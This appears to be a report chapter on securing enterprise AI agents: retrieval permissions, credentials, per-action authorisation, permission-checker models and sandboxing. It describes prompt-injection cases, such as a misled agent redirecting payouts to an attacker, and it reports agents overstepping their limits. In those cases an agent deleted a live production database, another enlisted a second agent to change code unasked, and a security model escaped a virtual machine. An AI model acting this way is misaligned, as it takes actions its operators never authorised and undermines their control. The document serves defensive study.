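A firm that builds its own assistant also has to decide where in the search to check permissions. Retrieval usually works as follows:

1. The system splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. The system stores the lists in an index along with the text and, ideally, a record of who may read it.
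4. When an employee asks a question, the system converts it in the same way and passes the closest few passages, perhaps five, to the language model.

The search ranks passages by relevance, which has nothing to do with permission. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an insurance officer who may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. The two claims could be almost identical in wording. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, therefore require a secure system to return a document *d* to a user *u* asking a question *q* only if

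relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit,

where θ is the minimum relevance and *P* is the access policy.

Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, tested a permission check on 300 synthetic documents belonging to finance, engineering and legal departments. They made 300 requests for another department's material. Without the check, 98–100% of the requests returned material the requester was not allowed to see. With it, none did. Their 90 prompt injections also failed, because the search never gave the model the forbidden text. The check added about 19 milliseconds to answers that took several seconds. It has to run on a server the firm controls, since an attacker who takes over an employee's own software could skip it.

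### Filtering before or after the search

The system can apply permissions during the search, so that it considers only documents the employee may read, or it can search everything and discard forbidden passages before they reach the model. Both methods kept other departments' documents out of the results in Arceo and Narsing's tests, but filtering afterwards made the search much less useful. With that method, the search found all the relevant permitted passages in a collection of 100 passages but only 0.2% of them in a collection of 50,000, because forbidden passages had taken almost all the places in the initial results.

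The same thing could happen at the example firm. After the clean-up, an employee may read 8,000 of 5 million documents, or 0.16%. Suppose the system fetches the 25 closest matches and then removes the forbidden ones. If relevance and permission were unrelated, the chance that nothing would remain is

0.9984^25 ≈ 96%.

In practice, people mostly ask about their own work, so the result would be better than this. Still, stricter permissions make filtering afterwards less effective, and developers may be tempted to loosen the permissions to get better answers.

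Late filtering can also leak data. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (USENIX Security Symposium, 2026), Espiritu and Cash showed that a legitimate user of a shared database could reconstruct hidden records from indirect signals, even though the filter removed those records from every result. They demonstrated this on PostgreSQL, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, three widely used systems.

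Espiritu and Cash's finding weakens a claim in *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), which recommends moving permission checks from application code into PostgreSQL. In a simulation of 1,000 queries, application code with realistic bugs leaked data in 0.2% of cases and the database never did, which the paper presents as structurally guaranteed. However, the test looked only at the results that the queries returned. The advice is still good, because one check in the database is harder to forget than many in application code. Espiritu and Cash's attack requires the ability to run particular kinds of query, so a firm can reduce the risk by giving the assistant a few fixed searches instead of direct access to the database.

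Language models are much less reliable than ordinary software at enforcing permissions. In *ARBITER* (2025), a model acting as the permission filter was 85% accurate. In *Contextual Candour* (2026), a model that was supposed to withhold information according to the reader's role leaked it in 46.5% of cases on one dataset. The rate fell to 33.8% when the same model checked its finished answers, and to 10.4% when a stronger model checked them. Newer models would probably do better, but ordinary software can look up whether an employee may open a file.

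Blocking exact quotation does not fully protect the data either. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped their test system from copying long word sequences, but an attacker who asked three questions in a row, adapting them along the way, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

### One index or several

Separate indexes give stronger protection because a search in one cannot return anything from another. A mistake in a filter for the sales index cannot expose a planned acquisition if the acquisition papers are in a different index. The drawbacks are cost and duplication. If every index served a single combination of groups, ten groups would need up to 1,023 indexes.

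| Design | Main weakness | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Shared index, filtered during the search | Depends on accurate, current permission records | Most company documents |
| Shared index, filtered after the search | Searches forbidden text and may miss permitted text | A second check only |
| Separate indexes | Duplication and extra maintenance | The most sensitive documents |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines the three methods, and the example firm could do the same. It would keep most documents in one index, filter during the search and check the results again afterwards, and put personnel, legal and acquisition papers in separate indexes.

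### Stale permissions

An index usually holds a copy of each document's permissions, and the copy can become out of date. Suppose an employee moves from human resources to sales on a Monday, and the index updates its permissions every Sunday night. SharePoint blocks the employee from opening personnel files from Monday, but the assistant can keep quoting them for the rest of the week.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar weakness in agents that rely on saved access decisions. In their hypothetical example, an attacker compromises a scheduling component of a customer-support agent. The agent then uses sensitive account functions because it relies on permissions it checked at start-up. A firm can reduce this risk by checking permissions in the original system again before giving the model any passage. This adds little work because the search has already narrowed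 millions of passages to a handful.

Deletion can also be incomplete. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that embeddings marked as deleted can stay in an index until someone rebuilds it, and that an attacker with access to the index may be able to recover text from them.

### Leaks through shared memory

Assistants that save notes for later sessions can pass information between users even when every document has the right permissions. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents with shared memory accidentally carry one user's information into another's work. For example, a manager might discuss a colleague's illness with a team assistant, which saves a note and later uses it to explain a delay to someone else.

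*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with synthetic users that traced leaks between users to searches of a shared pool of memories. Giving each user a separate store, filtering memories by owner, or checking ownership before the model sees a memory could each block these leaks. The check has to apply at the level where people need separation, which may be a group within a customer's organisation. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that one memory service let an agent read another group's records because the service checked only that both groups belonged to the same customer. After a fix on 31 May 2026, none of 36 repeat attempts succeeded.

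Data can also leak through lower layers of software that developers rarely think of as memory. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a 2023 fault in ChatGPT in which a cancelled request left data in a shared connection, and the next user received it. The data included names, billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers.

Group chats need a stricter rule because every participant sees the answer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that the assistant retrieve only documents that every participant may read. When a user asks the firm to forget something, the firm also has to delete any summaries made from it, because tests in *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) showed that deleting the original text alone was not enough.

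### The platform's own data: McKinsey's Lilli

Employees paste contracts into chats, upload spreadsheets and discuss clients, so an AI platform gradually collects sensitive material. The permissions on the original documents do not protect these copies. The platform also stores system prompts, the assistant's standing instructions.

An intrusion into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, showed how much data such a platform can hold. On 28 February 2026 the security start-up CodeWall had an autonomous agent attack Lilli without credentials. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March, reports that within two hours the agent could read and change the entire production database. The agent had found 22 interfaces that required no login, and one of them was vulnerable to SQL injection because the programmers had parameterised the values that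 users submitted but not the field names.

| Data CodeWall reported it could reach | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chat messages, stored as plain text | 46.5 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| Document passages for retrieval | 3.68 million |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| System prompts and model configurations | 95 |

CodeWall reported the vulnerability to McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected interfaces the next day. In a statement on 11 March, McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, with an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. A person close to McKinsey told the press that file names were visible, but that the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk".

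The two accounts are partly compatible, since CodeWall counted what its agent could reach and McKinsey described what it believed anyone had accessed. McKinsey's statement neither confirms nor disputes the 46.5 million figure. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), an outside commentary, describes the vulnerability as credible but the claimed scope as not fully supported by evidence. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the post before publication. This lends the figures some support, though it is also CodeWall's account. He added that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for over two years.

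CodeWall's ability to change system prompts may have been the most dangerous part of its access. It did not report altering any, but an attacker could have rewritten them to make the assistant give bad advice to thousands of consultants or to remove its restrictions. A firm can prevent this by storing prompts apart from chat data, reviewing each change and ensuring that the account behind the search box cannot edit them.

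Deleting old chats would limit how much an attacker could steal. CodeWall reported that Lilli handled more than 500,000 prompts a month. At that rate, keeping chats for 90 days would leave about 3 million messages, counting one reply per prompt, instead of 46.5 million. Employees would lose their older conversations, and the firm would have to exempt records it must keep by law.

### Costs and limits

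The software for a SharePoint clean-up can be cheap. According to Petri, a firm with even one Copilot licence gets SharePoint Advanced Management at no extra charge. The main cost is staff time, and reliable figures for a complete clean-up are scarce. EPC Group notes that administrators can start access reviews for up to 1,000 sites a month from the standard report and need scripts to cover more. If the example firm had 3,000 sites and each review took an hour, the first round would take three months and 3,000 hours of work, or nearly two years of one person's time. Employees create new links every day, so the firm would have to repeat the reviews.

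The clean-up cannot protect documents that an employee needs. The typical employee's assistant can still reach 160 sensitive documents, and a finance director's can reach many more. The clean-up also does not keep out hostile instructions, because they can arrive in an ordinary email that the employee is allowed to read.

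## Giving agents their own identities, credentials and tool permissions

When a hostile email misleads an AI agent, the damage depends on whose authority the agent is using. Firms are used to giving accounts to employees and ordinary software, but an agent fits neither pattern well because it chooses its own actions yet takes them on someone else's behalf. The firm has to decide which identity the agent presents to other systems, what credential proves that identity and which actions the credential allows.

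### Three kinds of identity

The easiest arrangement is to let the agent use an employee's login. Clinton accepts this for an assistant that an employee operates directly, because that employee is responsible for the outcome. But a misled agent can then do anything the employee can do. The mail and finance systems may also record only the employee's name, in which case an investigator cannot tell the agent's actions from the employee's.

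Giving an agent its own account means it appears under a separate name in the records, and the firm can restrict it to one job, such as sorting support tickets. But the account has the same rights no matter who makes the request. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, this is how an insider got a patching agent to delete firewall logs.

Under delegation, the agent has its own identity and also carries proof that a particular employee has given it a particular task. OpenAI recommends this, with each request showing who is acting, on whose behalf and for what purpose, in a form that another system can verify. Clinton is more cautious, warning that accountability becomes ambiguous when an agent takes an employee's identity into systems the employee is not watching. Recording both identities makes clear who did what, but it does not establish who is accountable for a mistake the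 agent makes overnight, so the firm should name that person beforehand.

| Arrangement | What other systems record | What a misled agent can use |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's login | The employee | Everything the employee can do |
| Agent's own account | The agent | Everything the account can do, whoever asks |
| Delegated authority | The employee, the agent and the task | Only what the task needs and both may do |

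### The confused deputy

Delegation helps mainly with the confused deputy problem, in which a user with few rights steers a program that has more. Suppose an intern at the example firm can open 8,000 documents, while an assistant's account can open all 5 million. If the assistant relies on its own rights, the intern can read the payroll by asking for it. Under delegation, the assistant may take an action only if it falls within

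the employee's rights ∩ the agent's rights ∩ the scope of the task,

where ∩ means the overlap. The intern then gains nothing from the agent's wider access.

The overlap gives less protection against a stranger who has no rights but steers the agent through an email. If the employee works in accounts, the overlap may well include permission to change a supplier's bank details. The firm therefore also has to check the values in each request, such as the account number.

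Common software for building agents leaves this check to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. In one test, a model misled by an email issued a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain ran the call because the tool was permitted and the account number had the right format. ScopeGate, a small program that compares the account with a list of verified ones, refused the same call. The list must come from a source that the model cannot influence, because otherwise the email could corrupt the list too.

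ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, along with 29 unauthorised requests from an AI attacker that was told why each request was refused and adapted. The prepared attempts had exposed an error in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that never counts as over a limit. The tests used simulated payments and only ten legitimate requests, so they give little idea of how often ScopeGate would obstruct real work.

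### Exchanging a task token for a short-lived credential

OpenAI advises firms not to give agents long-lived or shared credentials, such as passwords and permanent keys. Instead, the firm creates a token for each task, and the agent's software exchanges it for narrower credentials as the work proceeds. At the example firm, a buyer might ask an agent to check a supplier's delivery terms and draft a reply:

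1. The buyer signs in through the firm's usual login page. The agent's software proves its own identity separately.
2. An authorisation service creates a task token that records the buyer, the agent and the purpose. It covers reading this supplier's contracts and drafting mail.
3. To open a contract, the harness presents the task token and requests a credential for the contract store.
4. The service checks that the buyer may read the contract, that the firm has approved the agent for this store and that the request fits the task. It then issues a credential that works only at the contract store, only for reading and only for 15 minutes.
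5. The store checks the credential and applies its own rules before returning the contract.
6. If hostile text in the contract leads the agent to ask for the supplier's bank details, the service refuses, because the task does not cover them.
7. When the draft is ready, the task ends and the service stops issuing credentials for it.

An agent's credentials should stay out of the text the model reads, so that they cannot leak into an answer or a log. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends much the same for coding agents. An agent asked to fix a failing test should not also get write access to the system that builds and releases the software.

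A time limit is a crude way to end access. *Lingering Authority* (2026) is named after access that outlasts the step that justified it. In its example, an agent changing a timeout setting in one file briefly needs to edit a second. A fixed list of permitted files would leave the second file open for the rest of the task, whereas the paper's system, Portico, withdraws access when that step ends. A 15-minute credential has the same problem to a lesser degree if the step takes 20 seconds.

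### Stolen tokens

An attacker who steals an AI tool's access token can use it without having to trick the model. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Salesloft Drift, an AI chat tool for sales teams. Many firms had connected Drift to Salesforce, which stores their customer records. The connections used OAuth, a standard that lets one application access another on a user's behalf without the user's password. According to Google's threat-intelligence team, the attackers used the tokens between 8 and 18 August to export data from customers' Salesforce systems, then searched it for passwords and access keys. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Because the tokens were genuine, the attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

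Ten days would be more than enough at the example firm. With a 90-day token for the assistant's original account, a thief reading 10 documents a second could make 77.8 million reads, enough to copy the whole store 15 times. Cutting the token's life to 15 minutes reduces this to

15 × 60 × 10 = 9,000 reads.

That is a fall of more than 99.9%, but it may not be enough. Even after the permissions clean-up, a thief with a typical employee's token could copy all 8,000 documents open to that employee before the token expired. The firm therefore also needs to limit the rate of reading. If an ordinary task opens 20 documents, a cap of 100 per credential would rarely interrupt anyone's work. A thief would then get about two sensitive documents instead of 160.

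An attacker who controls the agent can keep requesting new credentials. At one every 15 minutes, the attacker would get 96 a day and could read 9,600 documents, so the firm also needs a daily cap for each employee. Refresh tokens, which many OAuth systems issue, cause a similar problem because they let an application get new access tokens without asking the user again. If an attacker steals a refresh token, giving access tokens a short life offers little protection. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing their tokens to attackers.

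### Standards for agent identity

Firms can build most of this from existing standards, but nobody has yet settled how they should apply to agents. In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, standardised a way to exchange one OAuth token for another. OpenAI cites a newer draft by Kasselman and colleagues on authentication and authorisation for AI agents. The draft is an individual submission, not an IETF standard.

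NIST's work is also at an early stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how firms could apply identity standards to agents. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In mid-November, the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, still listed the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description to follow. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the page's term for AI.) NIST has also begun a series of posts on the subject. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026)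 followed in October. A firm that deploys agents now should expect to revise its arrangements and ask each vendor which parts of the token exchange its product supports.

### Permission by action

Connecting an agent to a mail system makes several actions possible, and they carry very different risks. Clinton recommends choosing among them one at a time, for instance by letting an agent search but not delete, or draft but not send. Anthropic's business products let administrators do this for the whole firm or for particular roles. The example firm might choose these settings:

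| System | Allow | Require a person's approval | Leave out of the tool list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Search, read, draft | Send | Delete, forward automatically |
| Documents | Search, read | Share with another team | Delete, change permissions |
| Customer records | Look up one customer | Correct a record | Delete, export the whole list |

An agent cannot delete data through a connector that has no delete action. Clinton cautions that an agent with access to an engineer's browser or command line could still delete the same data.

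The permission behind the connector should be just as narrow, because a thief with the token can use every operation it covers, including those the connector does not offer. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the actions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors offered with the permissions they requested, and found six connectors that requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only read actions, but its permissions covered 50 operations, including changing and deleting mail, when 32 would have been enough. Claude's Google Drive connector also offered only read actions, but included an optional permission to change and delete files. The vendors may have corrected these since, but the same comparison is worth making for any connector, and an administrator can do it.

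Permission for a single tool can also be too broad. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a user lets a file-search tool run without asking in a sales folder, but the tool can still search the user's home folder. Permission for a general file tool may cover both listing files and deleting them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore divides least privilege into five decisions:

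- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the tool
- which values the call may contain
- how much of the result goes back to the model
- how much authority a second agent receives when the first hands it part of the work

A firm should set an agent's tool permissions itself rather than leave the choice of tools to the agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

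### When a tool or a model changes

OpenAI recommends an inventory that records each tool's owner, the agents that may use it and the effect it should have. A gateway can then refuse any unlisted tool, even if an agent discovers it independently. The inventory needs checking after updates, because an update may give a read-only connector write access. OpenAI advises firms to block a new action until the tool's owner has reviewed it.

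Reviewers also have to consider combinations of tools. A tool that reads confidential data and a tool that sends messages outside the firm may each be reasonable alone, but an agent with both could leak that data. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) proposes rules that forbid such combinations.

Combinations can extend across agents. Anthropic's incident-response agent got a second agent to write a code fix after a model upgrade, though nothing else had changed. Clinton's team later read the first agent's logged reasoning, in which it concluded that it had finished its assigned work, that no human had arrived and that it could try to fix the fault. Clinton judges that the worst likely result was a proposed code change containing a line from the production logs. He advises firms to limit what an agent can access and do, rather than rely on what they believe the current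 model is capable of.

Reviewing each agent's permissions alone would not have revealed this route. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) suggests mapping which agents can influence one another. Two agents are linked if one can write something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. An agent's potential authority then includes the actions of every agent it can reach through significant links. Parisel treats message links as two-way because a reply can carry hostile instructions. On that view, Anthropic's reviewers should also ask whether someone who misled the coding agent could use it to get production logs from the incident-response agent. The map shows only what might be possible. In a firm where most agents read the same chat channels, it could link nearly all of them, so the results depend heavily on the reviewer's threshold for a significant link.

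### A permitted payment and an unauthorised contract

OpenAI's invoice agent, which tries to renew a lapsing subscription, could pass most of these checks. Even ScopeGate would probably allow the payment, because the vendor's account is on the verified list and the amount is below the limit. But the renewal is also a contract, which the agent has no authority to make.

The firm can prevent this by linking the agent's authority to the purpose of each payment. For example, a credential could allow the agent to pay one numbered invoice that matches an approved purchase order. The renewal has no purchase order, so the agent could not get a credential and would have to refer it to someone who can approve new commitments. Routine invoices would go through as before. The method works only if the firm has written down which invoices count as routine.

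### Who writes the policy

Administrators can write rules for an agent whose job seldom changes, such as paying invoices. General-purpose agents are harder to write rules for because each request needs a different policy. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the employee then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change. By then, the agent may have read hostile text that could influence the new policy.

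Some coding agents can use a second model, called a permission checker, to approve or block actions in place of the employee. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three such products on 128 tasks, including restarting services and deleting old files. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the checker approved.

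Using a stronger model as the checker did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code made slightly more of these errors. Claude Code's errors fell from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts, and Claude Code blocks an action when the checker refuses. As a result, it also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another test, up from 23.

The main cause was missing rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. Yang and colleagues then added a statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to Alex. With these statements, the checkers approved 8–26% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the statements, they proposed no out-of-scope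 actions in 384 runs. These are best-case results, because the statements came from the same answer key that defined the errors. However, eight statements covered all 128 tasks, so writing scope rules for repetitive work need not take much work.

Software can also work out the permissions. MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, takes the agent's plan and looks for the smallest set of OAuth permissions that would allow it. It chooses the permissions *v* that minimise

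Σ cost(*v*) · *x*(*v*),

where *x*(*v*) is 1 if the system grants permission *v* and 0 if it does not, provided that every planned call has at least one granted permission that allows it. The cost of a permission is the number of operations it unlocks. If one permission covers a whole task but unlocks 12 operations, and two narrower ones cover it between them with a total of 8, MiniScope picks the narrower pair. Language models given the same problem found the best answer only 70–83% of the time for leading commercial models of 2025, and 20–34% for open ones. The commercial models' mistakes were mostly permissions that were too broad.

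MiniScope finds a minimal set of permissions for the agent's plan, but the agent may have been misled when it wrote that plan. The system therefore asks the user to approve any new permission. If an email tells an agent to delete it after replying, the user sees an unexpected request for permission to delete. Simulated Gmail users had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were, which is often enough that real users might stop reading the prompts. MiniScope also cannot stop misuse within a permission, such as sending a message to the wrong person. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best set of permissions is unique. Two sets may both be enough for a task without either containing the other. Choosing between them requires a judgement about risk, but counting operations treats deleting a message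 as no worse than listing one.

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to describe each action and fixed rules to decide whether to allow it. The model assesses five things: whether the user wants an action at all, how clear the request is, how risky the action is, whether the tool serves the request and whether the values in the call match it. Suppose Alice asks an agent to refund Bob $1,500, but an attacker, Eve, has left a note in the transaction history telling the agent to pay her. If the agent tries to pay Eve, the payment tool fits the request but the recipient does not, so a rule blocks the payment, and the agent can then pay Bob.

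In tests with five standard kinds of injection, MetaPermit cut the success rate of attacks on an open model, Qwen3-235B, from 26.5% to zero. It also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 62% to 50% overall, and from 69% to 19% on a set of GitHub tasks. Its decisions were also inconsistent. When Ma and colleagues repeated each of 50 decisions 20 times, MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for only 42% of them, compared with 32% for a model that decided directly. In a separate test, MetaPermit blocked all 95 malicious actions even though the attack text revealed the rules and told the model how to answer. With a sample of that size, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. The fixed rules make each decision easier to trace, but they cannot correct a wrong answer from the model.

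These errors are a reason to let software narrow an agent's permissions but not extend them. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions a task needed and granted sensitive ones it did not need. If administrators set a ceiling for each role, as Noyan also proposes, a wrong inference can stop the agent from working but cannot let it delete a database. Administrators would write the ceilings and the scope rules for common tasks, and software would choose the permissions for each request within them.

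### Google's Beyond Zero

Google plans to combine fixed rules with an AI judgement of each action. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) presents the design as an extension of BeyondCorp, which checks the employee and the laptop before letting a request through to an application. Beyond Zero would check each action on each piece of data, whether a person or an agent requests it.

The fixed rules always apply as a minimum. An AI system then weighs the requester's job, current assignments and recent behaviour against the sensitivity of the data. It prepares much of this information in advance, because a slow check on every action would hold up work. The system can allow the action, refuse it or issue a challenge, such as requiring the employee to touch a security key or get a manager's approval. If the risk looks serious, a "containment" withdraws some or all of the requester's access,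 and in some cases only the security team can restore it.

In Valente and Zalewski's example, an agent called SalesGenie, which is allowed to read sales reports, tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. BeyondCorp would allow this, because the employee, the agent and the machine all have valid credentials. Beyond Zero finds that the employee works only on financial-services customers in the Northeast, while the document's usual readers are the strategy and finance teams. A rule requires a matching work assignment for data this sensitive, so the employee has to confirm the request and get approval from the team that owns the document. When the employee fails to do so, and a slower analysis finds further signs of risk, the system cuts off access.

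An attacker may be able to fool the judge as well as the agent. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a gatekeeper that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still leaves 1% that an attacker can exploit. If the example firm's assistant attempted 36,000 forbidden reads in an hour, 360 would get through. A containment would probably stop such a noisy attack early, but a patient attacker could try a few requests at a time. The permission checkers that Yang and colleagues tested did far worse than 99%. Beyond Zero would have an advantage over them, because records of work assignments supply some of the missing rules. However, AI would also help to classify the data, and if it marked the strategy document as routine, the rule about work assignments would not apply.

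If the judge can only add restrictions, an attacker who fools it still has to get past the fixed rules, and the firm is no worse off than without a judge. But Valente and Zalewski also envisage letting the system skip some security checks when behaviour looks normal. An attacker who could imitate an employee's habits would then face fewer checks.

Valente and Zalewski describe a design and a vision but give no results. Google's announcement, *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026), reports that early internal deployments have improved the detection of access abuse, but it gives no figures and leaves implementation data to later papers. The payout test already gives firms grounds for checking each action with fixed rules. They have no comparable evidence yet for estimating how much protection Google's AI judge would add or how often it would interrupt legitimate work.

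## Isolating the agent and controlling where data can be sent

Tool permissions limit what an agent can do through its connectors, but many agents can also write and run programs. An assistant asked to tidy a spreadsheet may write a short script, which can open any file or network connection that the machine allows. The firm therefore needs limits that apply to everything the agent runs. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Egress control limits where the program can send data.

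### Separating the agent from other systems

Segmentation means dividing a network into parts so that an intruder in one part cannot move freely into the others. A firm should run each AI agent in an environment separated from production systems, other agents and the employee's own machine.

The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database was supposed to be working in a test environment. If that environment had no network route to production, the command could not have reached the database. By July 2026, according to Clinton, an internal agent was writing more than half of the code submitted for review at Anthropic. He considers this safe mainly because the agent works in temporary virtual machines, separated from production keys and accounts, and a person reviews the code. For office agents, he advises limiting connectors to corporate data and keeping them out of production data, so an assistant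 might read mail and contracts but not the databases behind the firm's live products.

Agents also need to be separated from one another. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a design for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of servers. It recommends a new sandbox for each session. If a sandbox is reused for another user, files or hostile instructions from one session can affect the next. The design also puts the sandboxes in their own section of the system and gives them no rights to manage the rest.

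An employee's laptop is a risky place to run an agent because it holds saved logins and private files. Running the agent on a server avoids that exposure, but the agent then cannot use local files. The firm can also split the work, as in a setup Red Hat tested where the model and most of the harness run in Anthropic's cloud, while commands and file access happen on the customer's servers. Red Hat presents this as keeping the firm's data on its own servers. That is true of the stored files, but the results of each command go back to the model in Anthropic's cloud. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* likewise says that sandboxing its coding agent does not change what goes to the model provider.

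In the split arrangement, the customer is responsible for isolating the commands. Red Hat did this with OpenShell, an open-source sandbox that denies all network access by default, and destroyed each sandbox after its session. Red Hat describes the work as an early validation and not yet a product.

### Three kinds of sandbox

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of its three main agent products. The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a short-lived container whose files disappear when the session ends. A container gives a program its own files and processes, but the program still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel could let it escape. Anthropic adds gVisor, software that handles the program's requests to the operating system so that few reach the real kernel. Nothing runs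 on the user's machine, so the main danger is to Anthropic's infrastructure and to other customers.

Sandboxing an agent with gVisor adds little delay in ordinary office use. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, found that gVisor added about 2–5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500–3,000 milliseconds to respond. gVisor can be more disruptive in software development, since *Sandlock* (2026) notes that it can slow build tools or fail to run them properly.

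Claude Code, the coding agent, works on the developer's own machine and relies on an operating-system sandbox. The operating system blocks sandboxed commands from writing outside the project folder or connecting to unapproved sites. Such sandboxes start quickly. *Sandlock* presents one that aims to start in under 10 milliseconds, and argues that a container is excessive for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds. Anthropic's sandbox also reduced permission prompts by 84%, but users still have to judge the rest, which requires understanding shell commands.

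Claude Cowork is for office staff, whom Anthropic does not expect to have that understanding. It runs code in a full virtual machine, which has its own kernel and can reach only the folders mounted in it, mainly a workspace that the user chooses. Credentials stay outside the virtual machine, in the computer's normal password store. At first the harness also ran inside, but any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the harness out, where the virtual machine no longer restricts it, and kept the code inside. It considers the loss of security minimal.

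| | Server container (claude.ai) | Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | Virtual machine (Cowork) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Anthropic's own infrastructure and other customers | Files outside the project, against changes; the network | Everything outside the mounted folders |
| What a misled agent can still damage | Files in the session | The project folder | The mounted folders |
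| Cost | Starting a container; no lasting workspace | Very little delay | Starting a whole operating system |
| Reliance on the user's judgement | None | High, because the user must understand commands | Low, but the user chooses the folder |

Anthropic lists Cowork as not relying on the user for security, which is true of individual commands. But an employee who shares a folder full of contracts is still making a security decision. Anthropic lets administrators restrict which folders employees can share.

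A virtual machine is generally a stronger barrier than a container because it does not share the computer's kernel. It is less clear how a virtual machine compares with the sandbox built into macOS, and *SideKernel* (2026), which proposes a virtual machine for coding agents on Macs, leaves that question to future research. Virtual machines also vary in strength. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model built for security work escaped from an ordinary virtual machine but not from Firecracker, a minimal one designed for security. In Anthropic's experience, established sandboxing software held up, but the parts Anthropic had built around it failed.

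The settings matter as much as the type of sandbox. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Code sandbox lists several defaults that an administrator may want to change:

- The sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and it does not work on Windows without a Linux environment.
- If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. A setting makes the program exit instead.
- When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may try it again outside, usually after an approval. Administrators can disable this.
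- Sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, including files of credentials, unless the firm blocks them.
- The sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file tools and local connectors run outside it.

To cover the file tools and connectors as well, the firm can run the whole program in a container or virtual machine. Claude Code does not enforce this, so the firm has to use its device-management software to stop developers from running the program elsewhere.

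### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Clinton's rule is that the environment where an agent runs should never hold a credential worth stealing. The agent still has to log in to other systems, so a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential to approved requests. A proxy is a program that passes on network traffic and can inspect or change it. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source version that works as follows:

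1. The firm gives the real key to the proxy and specifies which sites may receive it.
2. The sandbox gets a placeholder, a random string that no outside service accepts.
3. The agent sends a request containing the placeholder.
4. If the request is going to one of the specified sites, and the placeholder is in the one field meant for it, the proxy substitutes the real key.
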